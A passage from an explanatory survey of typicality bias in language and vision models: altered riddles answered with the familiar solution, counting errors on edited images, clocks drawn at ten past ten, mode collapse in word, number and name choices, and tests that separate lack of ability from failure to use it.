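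About half of the steps were sound, and 25–35% were deductive or compounded failures. The most common kind of faulty premise was too little evidence, at 24–27%, and distorted clues made up 18–22%. These figures are rough because they come from an automatic labeller that agreed with people 71% of the time. The catalogue alone can't distinguish typicality errors from a lack of ability, since a small model could make any of these mistakes on an unfamiliar puzzle.

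In a familiar puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each chooses a direction at random. The probability that two of them collide is 3/4. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all go the same way and never collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4. They listed the eight possible combinations of directions, found the two without a collision and subtracted correctly. Their only mistake was at the start, where they treated each ant's direction as random. When checking a long answer, it therefore makes sense to confirm that the model solved the problem as written before checking the arithmetic.

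In another puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fires, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. The lions are the safe choice because they have starved to death. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed three years to three days, all three models still chose the lions. Their responses repeated the new number correctly but supported the old answer with a false claim that three days without food would leave lions dead or too weak to be dangerous.

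The official answer to this variant is the first room, but a room "full of fireplace of raging fires" doesn't sound safe. Fascendini and colleagues made a better version in which the first door leads to an empty room. Another item from *PHANTOM RECALL* asks whether a dog that crossed a river without wetting its fur is more likely to be bald or to have walked on ice. The official answer is that the dog is bald, but both options are trick answers. Answers had to match the official one, so the reported scores may be somewhat too low.

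### When the shape of the sentence is enough

Fascendini and colleagues didn't isolate the features of a riddle that trigger the old answer. Grammar may be one of them. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. They fine-tuned models on facts from Wikipedia and gave each topic its own template, so that statements linking places to countries, for example, all had the same structure. Then they changed the words or the structure and checked whether the model still gave the answer it had learned. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, did so at these rates:

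| Prompt | Rate of the learned answer |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 94% |
| Synonyms, same structure | 93% |
| Words of opposite meaning, same structure | 93% |
| Random words, same structure | 13% |
| Same meaning, new structure | 84% |
| Wording and structure from another topic | 40% |

Reversing the meaning of the sentence barely changed the rate, but using another topic's template cut it by more than half. The model was evidently relying on the form of the sentence as a cue to the answer.

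Sentence structure alone can trigger a learned answer, but models give that answer much more reliably when the words also make a fluent sentence. *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, an MIT News article by Zewe, describes how a model might answer "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" This is the best-known example from the research, but it suggests a stronger effect than the experiment found. Across the three models tested, random words in the right order produced the learned answer only 13–24% of the time.

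Shaib and colleagues created the link between topic and grammar on purpose, so their experiment shows that models can learn such a link, but not how much it matters in ordinary use. They also tested GPT-4o, but they call that result speculative because they couldn't confirm what it was trained on. They didn't test reasoning models. Altered riddles usually keep most of the original's words as well as its grammar, so they would give a model both cues.

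### Is the familiar answer a reasonable guess?

Someone who sends a model a famous riddle with one word changed may have mistyped it. If so, the familiar answer is the helpful one, and marking it wrong penalises the model for understanding what the person meant.

People make this kind of correction all the time. Most listeners who hear "The mother gave the candle the daughter" will assume that the speaker left out "to". *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to describe how such a listener infers the intended message. The listener weighs how likely anyone is to mean each message and how likely that message is to produce the words heard, allowing for slips. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* uses the same rule for sentences that a speech error, background noise or a lapse of attention may have corrupted. By the same logic, a model can process every word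 correctly and still assign a low probability to the writer having meant them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people mean the original cowboy riddle for every one who means the altered version, and that one in 500 of those who mean the original types the wrong day. Two people then send the altered text by mistake for every one who sends it on purpose, so the horse answer is the better guess. If the ratio is only 50 to one, with the same rate of typing errors, deliberate alterations outnumber mistakes by ten to one and the calendar answer is the better guess.

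Fascendini and colleagues replied, as mentioned earlier, that the models don't check for a trick. That is a little too strong, because the models used tricks much less often on altered riddles than on genuine ones. The reply also addresses a different objection, that riddles usually contain tricks, so the models may still have treated the change as a typing error.

Yan and colleagues tested that possibility with 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese. In one condition, they told more than 20 models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and should be taken literally. The average score on altered problems rose only from about 21 to 26 out of 100, still 47 points below the score on the originals without the notice. If the models had mainly been correcting supposed typing errors, the notice should have helped far more. It helped some models more than others. OpenAI's o1, for example,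 improved from 30 to 41. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the gap may be different in current systems.

The wording of a reply can also show whether the model deliberately corrected the puzzle. In one reply to the ants puzzle, the model wrote that it was interpreting "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction". This is a reasonable repair, since a choice with only one option can't be random, and the user can see the change and object to it. The replies about the lions are harder to defend because they don't mention that "three days" might be a slip for "three years". Instead, they accept three days and argue that the lions would be dead or harmless anyway.

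Sometimes people give the wrong answer because they fail to notice the altered detail, rather than because they correct it. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reports that early or smaller language models often gave the same answer, and argues that comparable failures in people and models don't prove that either is unable to reason. Someone who never noticed the wrong name can't have considered whether it was a slip, so the mistake isn't rational inference either.

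Test items can make the mistyping explanation implausible by including several changes that fit together. The egg riddle has an answer that is wrong on any reading, but "five people" could still be a slip for "six people". Suppose one slip happens once in 500 messages and slips are independent. Two particular slips would then happen together once in 250,000 messages. If 1,000 people mean the original for each one who means the altered version, deliberate alterations would outnumber mistakes by 250 to one.

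In the original of one of Fascendini's riddle pairs, a horse tied to a 5-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away, because the other end of the rope isn't attached to anything. The altered version ties the horse to a post and puts the food 3 metres away. The post rules out the old answer, the shorter distance makes it unnecessary, and nobody is likely to make both changes by accident. An exercise that can't be solved, however, may well contain a misprint. Yan and colleagues included 32 such exercises among their text problems, which leaves part of their result more open to the objection that a model could take the change for a misprint.

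Researchers can also restate the altered problem in words that resemble no famous puzzle, so that a model has no original to restore.

When the writer's intention is unclear, a good reply mentions the discrepancy. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis that includes deliberate typing errors, requires answers to recover the intended meaning where possible and explain any remaining ambiguity. Its October 2026 results show that models still tend to offer a familiar interpretation without reading closely, and that they miss changes to well-known literary passages.

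A model that silently restores the familiar version of a riddle does little harm, but the same error can be dangerous when the unusual detail is the reason for asking. Mount Sinai, a New York health system, describes a study of how models handle medical ethics. The study's lead author, Shelly Soffer, said that simple changes to familiar cases had exposed "blind spots that clinicians can't afford".

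## Recognising the error in questions about pictures

Pictures are a cleaner test than riddles for vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text and answer in words. If a photograph shows a dog with five legs, the fifth leg can't be dismissed as a typing error, as a changed word in a riddle might be. The evidence is in the picture, so researchers can change the picture and keep the question the same. They can also check separately whether a model counts well when the objects have no usual number.

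### Five-legged mammals and four-striped logos

Vo, Dang and colleagues (*Vision Language Models Are Biased*, 2025) altered pictures of familiar things and asked models to count. They had one model list 100 well-known animals and another draw each animal from the side and then add one leg. After discarding poor images by hand, they kept 91 animals: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They used each picture at three sizes, giving 273 images. They also altered logos (an Adidas logo gained a fourth stripe), flags, the pieces on chessboards, and the rows and columns of game boards. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

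The five models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the main test their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and only 2.12% on the animals. The 17.05% is inflated because one of the seven groups consisted of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, half of which were unaltered. Without that group the average is 11.4%.

The usual answer made up 75.7% of all answers, which is about 91% of the errors. The share varied with the kind of picture:

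| Altered picture | Right answers | Usual answers | Share of errors that were the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2% | 94% | 96% |
| Logos | 6% | 93% | 99% |
| Flags | 9% | 89% | 98% |
| Chess pieces | 26% | 68% | 92% |
| Game boards | 2% | 93% | 96% |
| Invented grids | 22% | 43% | 56% |

In the invented grids, one cell broke the pattern of the cells around it, and the "usual" answer was the number that fit the pattern. The models can't have learned these grids in training, so when they wrongly gave that number, they got it from the rest of the picture, much as Codex copied useless lines from nearby code.

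A model that recognises a dog can answer "four" without counting its legs, so the perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models knew the usual numbers but not that they could count.

The altered pictures weren't too hard to read. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 people. People who saw them for 0.2 seconds counted the altered animals correctly half the time and often gave the usual number instead. With two seconds, they were right 94% of the time.

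### Telling weak perception from bias

A model that sees poorly should make varied mistakes when counting the legs of a five-legged dog, answering three, four or six, while a biased model should answer four. The animal results strongly suggest bias, since fewer than 4% of the answers were something other than the right number or the usual one.

But weak perception can also lead a model to answer four. The model can easily miss one of a dog's five legs when it is behind another, and if it can make out the dog but not its legs, it will guess four. Errors concentrated on four therefore don't show that the model could have counted the legs.

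A model that answers "four" for a picture of a three-legged dog can't simply have overlooked a leg. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, covering 379 subjects and mostly small counts. Models gave the usual count for 64–67% of the pictures with parts removed, compared with 22–36% of those with parts added. If the errors came from overlooking parts, models would have given the usual count more often when parts were added.

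The 16 models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and the main tests ran without thinking mode. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. The majority answer of 25 human viewers was correct for 98.9% of ordinary pictures and 97.5% of altered ones. When the models got an altered picture wrong, they gave the usual count 77% of the time. The questions offered four numbers, so random wrong answers would have matched the usual count about a third of the time. When the models had to supply the number themselves, the share was still about 74%.

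Some of the errors do come from poor counting. On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. On ordinary pictures, accuracy did not fall in this way as the counts grew, presumably because the models could recall the answer.

Removing whatever makes the subject recognisable helps to separate bias from a lack of ability. When Vo and colleagues cut away or changed the backgrounds, the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%, and accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%. Other wrong answers also rose, from about 7% to 27%. Roughly half of the answers that moved away from the usual number became right and the rest became different mistakes, which shows that the models often counted poorly even when they didn't fall back on the usual answer.

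A hint can have the same effect. Vo and colleagues showed two models an example of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, then added that the next animal had an unusual number of legs:

| Model | Right before | Right after | Usual answer before | Usual answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 61% | 80% | 30% |
| o4-mini | 0.2% | 8% | 97% | 13% |

Before the hint, the errors of GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini looked much alike. After it, both mostly stopped answering "four". GPT-4.1 could evidently count many of the legs once it stopped relying on the usual number, but nearly 80% of o4-mini's answers were other wrong numbers.

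A user can check a single wrong answer in a similar way, by cropping the picture to the parts in question and asking again. If the answer changes from the usual number to the right one, bias was probably the main problem. If it changes to another wrong number, the model probably can't count those parts reliably.

### Newer models

Scores on ordinary counting tests provide another check. A table in ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0*, an announcement of new models from the Chinese technology company, lists results on the test by Vo and colleagues and on CountBench, a test of ordinary counting:

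| Model | Altered familiar pictures | Ordinary counting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6% | 97.3% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4% | 95.5% |

These models count about equally well in ordinary pictures but differ greatly on altered ones. Successive models from one company show a similar pattern. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports that the score on altered pictures rose from 26.5% with the earlier Seed1.5-VL to 62.0% with Seed1.8, while the score on ordinary counting rose from 91.8% to 96.3%. The small gain in ordinary counting is unlikely to explain the large gain on altered pictures. The bias can therefore shrink a great deal between generations of models, though the published scores aren't enough to tell which change in training was responsible.

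Progress can also be uneven within one model. GPT-5 got 85% of Vo and colleagues' chess-piece questions right but only 5% of their animal questions. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), which used a different set of altered pictures, GPT-5 gave the usual answer to 84.5% of the counting questions, the right answer to 15.1% and another answer to 0.4%. It had answered 93.2% of the questions about the original pictures correctly. On medical pictures it gave the usual answer 66.3% of the time, but it was right about only 60.8% of the originals, so some of its medical errors may come from trouble reading the images.

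### Where the usual count wins inside the model

In a typical vision-language model, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called features. A small connecting layer converts the features into a form a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The number of legs could get lost at any of these stages.

Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the internal features of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. The classifier was right 95% of the time with features from the vision encoder, 91% with features from after the connecting layer and 89% with features from the last layer of the language model. The model's own answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, and it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides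 what the encoder detects.

The result is good evidence that the information survives to the last layer, but prior knowledge may not be the only thing that keeps the model from using it. In the same test with four or five plain rectangles, which have no usual number, the classifier scored 98–100% but the model scored only 66%. So the model has trouble turning its features into a count even when there is no familiar answer. The classifier may also have picked up traces of the editing that added the legs.

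Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, which made almost no difference, so the models were evidently recognising the subject from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, as did a warning that some images were altered and that the model should count only what it saw. The small effect of the warning makes it unlikely that the models were mainly treating the extra parts as flaws in the picture. A similar notice also made little difference with Yan and colleagues' altered problems.

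They then measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts 35% more attention when it answered correctly than when it didn't, and Gemma-3-4B gave them 20% more. To test whether attention affects the answer, the researchers increased it directly. A model computes a score $z$ for each part of the input and passes the scores through softmax, so the change

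$$\tilde z = z + \log \alpha$$

multiplies the weight of that part by $\alpha$ before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. They set $\alpha$ to 2 or 3 for the counted parts, in the parts of the network that already attended to them most.

This raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models. The models received no new information, so they already had some of what they needed. But 3.3 points is an optimistic figure, because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and kept the best. The gap in accuracy between ordinary and altered pictures was 42 points, and so far the researchers have linked at most a small part of it to too little attention to the right place.

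### Illusions where there are none

A picture's familiar original can also be a famous optical illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) includes a version in which the lines really do have very different lengths. An "illusion-illusion" is a figure like this, which resembles an illusion but is as it appears. Other examples were a plain duck in place of the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, and circles that both looked and were different in size.

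Ullman made ten such figures and showed them to eight models, along with the real illusions and simpler control pictures. The three strongest models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, treated most of the illusion-illusions as illusions. They treated nearly all of them as illusions when the question began "In the following visual illusion", though this is less surprising because the question wrongly called the picture an illusion.

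The controls were there to catch models that would fail on the altered figure without associating it with an illusion, such as one that calls any two lines equal. The three leading models described some of the controls as illusions too. One possible reason is that questions such as "Are the horizontal lines crooked or straight?" are typical of illusions, so the wording alone may bring out the familiar answer. The weaker models did badly on all three kinds of picture, which looks more like poor perception.

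Ullman used only ten figures and judged what people would see in them without testing anyone. Vo and colleagues' larger set, with six kinds of illusion, suggests the same bias toward the well-known answer in four of their five models. Those four were right on 73–92% of the originals but only 5–27% of the versions in which the answer was reversed. The fifth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better on the altered versions (66%) than on the originals (43%).

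### Clocks stuck at ten past ten

Image generators make the same kind of error. Advertisements usually show watches at 10:10, and the generators often draw that time whatever the user asks for. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 20 current image models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Other AI models then read the dials without being given the requested times.

Of the 540 dials, 43% showed the right time within a small tolerance and 25% showed 10:10. The rest had swapped hands, overlapping hands or some other mistake. So 10:10 accounted for 44% of the wrong dials, far more than any single time would by chance. When the prompt gave no time, 74% of the dials showed 10:10, which is mode collapse because any time would have been correct.

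Older generators did worse. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested four, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1. Fewer than 1% of the clocks the generators drew had both hands within 6 degrees of the requested time. They strongly favoured common poses such as 10:10. When asked for a particular fraction of a round object such as a pizza, they often drew the whole object or a conventional slice.

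This habit also hinders researchers who need unusual pictures for their tests. When Vo and colleagues asked for an Audi with five rings, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), only 110 of 302 pictures generated for the counting task were usable, though some were rejected only for being unclear or badly drawn. A test set of altered pictures that nobody has checked by eye may therefore contain ordinary ones, and a model that answers "four" for an ordinary Audi is right.

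Cazzaniga also attached a drawing of the three dials to the request, which raised the share of images with every clock right from 38% to 75% among the 18 models that accept such drawings. From text alone, MAI Image 2.5 drew every clock at 10:10, but with the drawing it got all nine of its images right, so it could draw the hands in other positions. Krea 2 got none right with or without the drawing. Ideogram 4.5 seldom drew 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, yet it got none of its nine images fully right when the prompt gave the times in digits. With the drawing, it got seven right. It probably had trouble working out where the hands go, which the drawing shows. In an earlier trial, some images had the requested time printed on the dial, for instance in the date window, while the hands still pointed to 10:10.

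## Judging when repetitive output counts as a wrong answer

Whether a repeated answer is an error depends on the request. A clock drawn at 10:10 is fine if the prompt gave no time, but wrong if the prompt asked for 2:35. There are three kinds of request.

Some requests, such as "Name a tree", accept any valid answer. A model that always answers "oak" lacks variety, but it is never wrong. Other requests concern a distribution, as when someone wants random numbers, simulated survey respondents or a varied dataset. A narrow set of answers to such a request is wrong, even though each answer looks fine on its own. Other requests name an unusual form, such as a poem without rhymes. If a model rhymes anyway, it has made a typicality error that can be seen from a single reply.

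Writers had noticed the repetition by 2022. The *'AI mode collapse' directory*, a reading list on the essayist Gwern's website, includes two pieces from that year, Janus's *Mysteries of Mode Collapse*, which has a section on "inescapable wedding parties", and Gwern's own *Generative AI Mode Collapse*. In 2023 Jentzsch and Kersting argued in *ChatGPT Is Fun, but It Is Not Funny!* that humour was still hard for language models. Hamilton's work on the stories about Amara, Rachel and Mary followed in 2024.

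### When any valid answer will do

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree." Early versions put 31 prompts to 44 models, and the October 2026 version put 96 prompts to 105 models, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

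To measure how far a model agrees with the others, Parikh scores each of its answers $a$ by

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n_a + 1}{N + V}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of times the other models gave that answer, $N$ is the total number of their answers and $V$ is the number of distinct answers. The added terms keep the score finite when no other model gave the answer. "Oak" scores about 0.1 bits, and an answer that one in eight of the others gave scores about 3. The models' averages ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model.

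A model can score high partly by giving invalid answers. Phi-4 gave "barometer" as a type of weather, and only 15 of 22 sampled answers that no other model gave were valid. The score also doesn't measure how much a model repeats itself, but counting its distinct answers does. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese all eight times, so its answer differed from most models' but never varied.

People's answers vary more than the models' do. In 18 of 20 categories, the models' top answer took a larger share than people's top answer did, with averages of 69% and 36%. The comparison is rough because the human answers came from American undergraduates around 2004, who listed as many examples as they could. Countries were an exception to the pattern. When asked for one, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers.

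Among the answers the models gave, their favourite was the most common word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", for example, but "carrot" made up 92% of the vegetables the models named. A word can be a typical answer to a particular question without being common overall. The base models that Parikh examined already ranked the favourite first among the leading answers in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

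Asking for something unusual can replace one common answer with another. When the prompt was "Name an unusual fruit", 44 models gave 12 different fruits, but durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%. Both fruits satisfy the request, so the repetition is a loss of variety rather than an error.

The requested format can also make answers more repetitive. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) reports that the share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64% when the prompt requested JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Less variety does no harm when a program extracts a date from an invoice, because only one value is right, but it matters more when the program is meant to suggest ideas.

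### When the request concerns a distribution

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 10. It answered 7 in 97% of the replies, or 194 times. Any one of those replies is acceptable, but a uniform distribution would give each number 10% of the time. The total variation distance measures the gap:

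$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{10}\left|p(n) - \frac{1}{10}\right|$$

Here $p(n)$ is the share of replies that gave the number $n$. The number 7 has 0.97 instead of 0.10, which is 0.87 too much. The other nine numbers have 0.03 between them instead of 0.90, which is 0.87 too little. So

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}(0.87 + 0.87) = 0.87$$

GPT-4o would have to change 87% of its replies to match the uniform distribution. A model that always gave the same number would have to change 90%, the maximum for ten options.

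Even a fair generator rarely scores a distance of zero. Its distance averages about 0.08 over 200 draws and about 0.35 over ten. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) reports the same effect for a lottery with 49 numbers, where simulations of 26 fair tickets gave a median effective number of values of only 38.5. A small sample should therefore be compared with fair samples of the same size. Ten identical replies are still strong evidence that a generator is not fair, since a fair one would produce them about once in a billion tries.

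With open models, researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the probabilities directly. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, multiplied the probabilities of each number's tokens by the probability that the model stops there, so that the probability of "1" doesn't include cases where the model goes on to write "17". For the range 1 to 10, 7 was the most likely answer in 28 of 33 combinations of instruction-tuned model and prompt format. In all 15 comparable pairs, the tuned model's distribution was further from uniform than its base model's. For the range 1 to 30, one small Gemma model's distance from uniform rose from 0.135 before tuning to 0.966 after, out of a maximum of 0.967.

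The tuned models also almost never gave the lowest or highest number in the range. Similarly, when asked for a number from 1 to 10, the six models in *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) mostly gave numbers from 4 to 8.

People also favor 7. Ansari cites surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people chose it from the digits 0 to 9. If the request is to imitate people, the target is therefore this human distribution and not the uniform one. GPT-4o's 97% is far too high for either distribution.

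However, a uniform set of numbers isn't always random. According to *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), models come closer to uniform when they write a sequence of numbers, but models with post-training repeat numbers less often than they would by chance. A model that repeatedly counted from 1 to 10 would have a total variation distance of zero from uniform, yet be completely predictable. For sequences, it therefore helps to check how often a number follows itself, which should be a tenth of the time.

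Jang and colleagues also specified uneven distributions. Told to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, GPT-4o answered A all 200 times. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it switched to B. The instruction evidently affected its answers, but the model always gave the likelier option instead of the requested mixture. That would be the best strategy for guessing a single draw, but it doesn't simulate the distribution.

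Simulated surveys show the same repetition. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion questions as people described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In a test with 50 repeats, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer every time. Repetition alone isn't necessarily wrong, since a real person would also tend to repeat an answer. But each description fits many people who disagree with one another, and the pooled answers differed from real Pew Research Center survey results by 0.46 on average. Using descriptions of the actual respondents didn't help, so a poor choice of simulated people doesn't explain the gap.

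### Recurring names and what happens after a ban

The same output can be acceptable for one user and a defect for another. A novelist who asks for one story may be happy with a heroine called Elara, but a publisher who asks for a thousand varied stories will not want Elara in hundreds of them.

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) studied 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. They adapted the earlier measure $C$ to give the chance that two different characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. Without any intervention, this chance averaged 7.3%, and each model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its characters on average.

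The researchers then gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. Matches among the banned names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but matches among other names reached 1.4%, the highest of the eight strategies tested. Gemma 3 27B used "Hemlock" 44 times, and a version of Gemma trained to avoid overused phrases used "Fitzwilliam" 51 times. Similarly, when Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, its most common choice from 1 to 100, it chose 37 in 52% of replies.

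Mozo Quesada and colleagues write that the new names concentrate "just as heavily", but by their own figures the total after the ban was about 1.6%, less than a quarter of what it had been. The bigger problem was that the names became less natural. The share of characters in English stories whose first name appears in American records fell from 52% to 20%, and the equivalent share in German fell from 43% to 9%.

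One model, Llama 3.3 70B, did get more repetitive. It had seldom named its characters before, but the ban seems to have prompted it to do so, and it used "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times. Its chance of a match rose from 2.8% to 8.1%, though the 2.8% is based on only about 30 characters.

As with the vegetables, the most frequent names in the stories didn't simply reflect how common those names are in real life. "Leo" ranked first in both the French stories and the French birth records, but it accounted for 16.6% of characters and 0.7% of births. In the other three languages, none of the five most frequent names in the stories was among the five most frequent in the birth records.

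### When the request names an unusual form

If someone asks for a villanelle, a 19-line poem that repeats two of its lines as refrains, and the model writes four rhyming quatrains, the result is the wrong kind of poem, even if it is good.

The largest study of poems by language models, *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), doesn't show how often models asked for rarer forms fall back on common ones. It collected over 1.1 million poems from 16 open models, covering 15 forms and 248 topics. It examined repeated words, openings and rhymes, but did not measure whether the poems kept to the requested form.

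They did find a lot of repetition. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Each model rhymed thousands of different words, but the most frequent 1% of its rhyming pairs made up 31–50% of its rhymes. In a collection of 1,442 human poems, the figure was 12%. Part of that gap may come from the size of the collections, because a larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more of the common ones.

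Matthews and Hamilton also compared poems on the same topic by dividing the number of distinct content words that two poems share by the number that appear in either. Haiku were the most alike, averaging 0.159, and couplets the least, averaging 0.082. Similar haiku can still be correct. Two of those about prison begin "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine". They share three of about 19 distinct content words, which gives about 0.16, and both have the required lines of five, seven and five syllables.

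A model asked for villanelles could fail in the opposite way by writing a hundred quatrains that have few words in common but are all in the wrong form. A reader could find the error in each poem separately by counting its lines and looking for the refrains.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the user asked for:

| Request | Suitable measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
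| Any valid answer, such as a tree | Distinct answers and the share of the most frequent one | Invalid answers |
| A known distribution, such as a fair random number | Total variation distance from that distribution | Patterns in the order of the answers |
| A varied collection with no exact target, such as stories | Chance that two items match, or their similarity, compared with a suitable human collection | Whether each item is any good |
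| An unusual form, such as a villanelle | Share of outputs that keep to the form | Repetition among the correct outputs |

A count of distinct answers can mislead, because 99 oaks and one elm count as two answers, just as 50 of each do. The effective number of answers corrects for this, but it ignores which answers are common. If a user asks for 70% A and 30% B and the model gives 30% A and 70% B, both distributions have an effective number of about 1.7, but the total variation distance between them is 0.4. Some models give answers that are too varied, and distance from the target detects this too.

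Similarity between outputs cannot show that they are wrong, because it doesn't measure whether they meet the request. Even as a measure of variety, a similarity score needs a reference point. For longer texts, researchers usually have a model turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and calculate the cosine similarity of the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues that used this method to argue that language models give strikingly similar answers.

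Jiang and colleagues compared replies to the same prompt with replies to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Almost any two answers to one question will look alike by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues instead picked out pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them were above 0.8, the level the earlier paper had treated as a sign of convergence. In that paper's data, 61.2% of pairs were above 0.8, so the models did repeat themselves more than a shared topic would explain.

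That still doesn't show that models' answers are more repetitive than people's. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the replies mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. A fair test needs human answers to the same prompt. The researchers tried to collect some online but abandoned them as a baseline because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

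## Testing whether the model lacks the ability or fails to use it

After a model gives a wrong answer, the next question is whether it could have given the right one. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. *Deflating Deflationism* applies this distinction to language models and argues that one failure seldom rules out an ability if there is a more plausible explanation for the failure. Typicality bias is one such explanation, and six tests can check whether it explains a particular failure. The first two need only a few prompts, and the later ones are hard to interpret without their results.

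### 1. Predict the familiar wrong answer

In a well-known puzzle, 100 people walk past a row of 100 closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes the state of every third one, and so on. Ten lockers end up open. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which only the first two people walk past, which leaves 50 lockers open. Gemini answered ten for both versions.

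Ten is a good prediction to write down in advance, because a model that had miscounted would be more likely to give 49 or 51. If most errors match the prediction, that is evidence for bias, while scattered errors are evidence for a capability limit. The match rate should be compared with the rate expected by chance. If a model picked at random among three plausible wrong answers, including the predicted one, a third of its errors would match on average, and eight or more matches in ten errors would happen only about three times in a thousand.

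This test doesn't work with yes-or-no questions. In another puzzle from the same study, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. The only wrong answer to the altered puzzle is the familiar "no", so every error matches the prediction, whatever caused it.

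Reading a model's reasoning can help in such cases. Malek and colleagues read the models' solutions to 97 altered puzzles and looked for material that belonged only to the original versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 of the puzzles wrong, and 30 of those solutions used something from the original. Of those 30, 20 were nearly identical to the original's solution. But borrowed reasoning doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes" to the altered chameleon puzzle after working through the algebra of the original proof, which the new version doesn't need.

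Even a high match rate doesn't prove that the model has the skill, as GPT-4's fluent wrong answers to the rare ciphers showed.

### 2. Run a competence control

A competence control restates the same problem in wording that doesn't resemble any well-known problem. If a model solves the control but fails the familiar-looking version, it has the ability and didn't use it. If it fails both, it may lack the ability, though the question could also be unclear.

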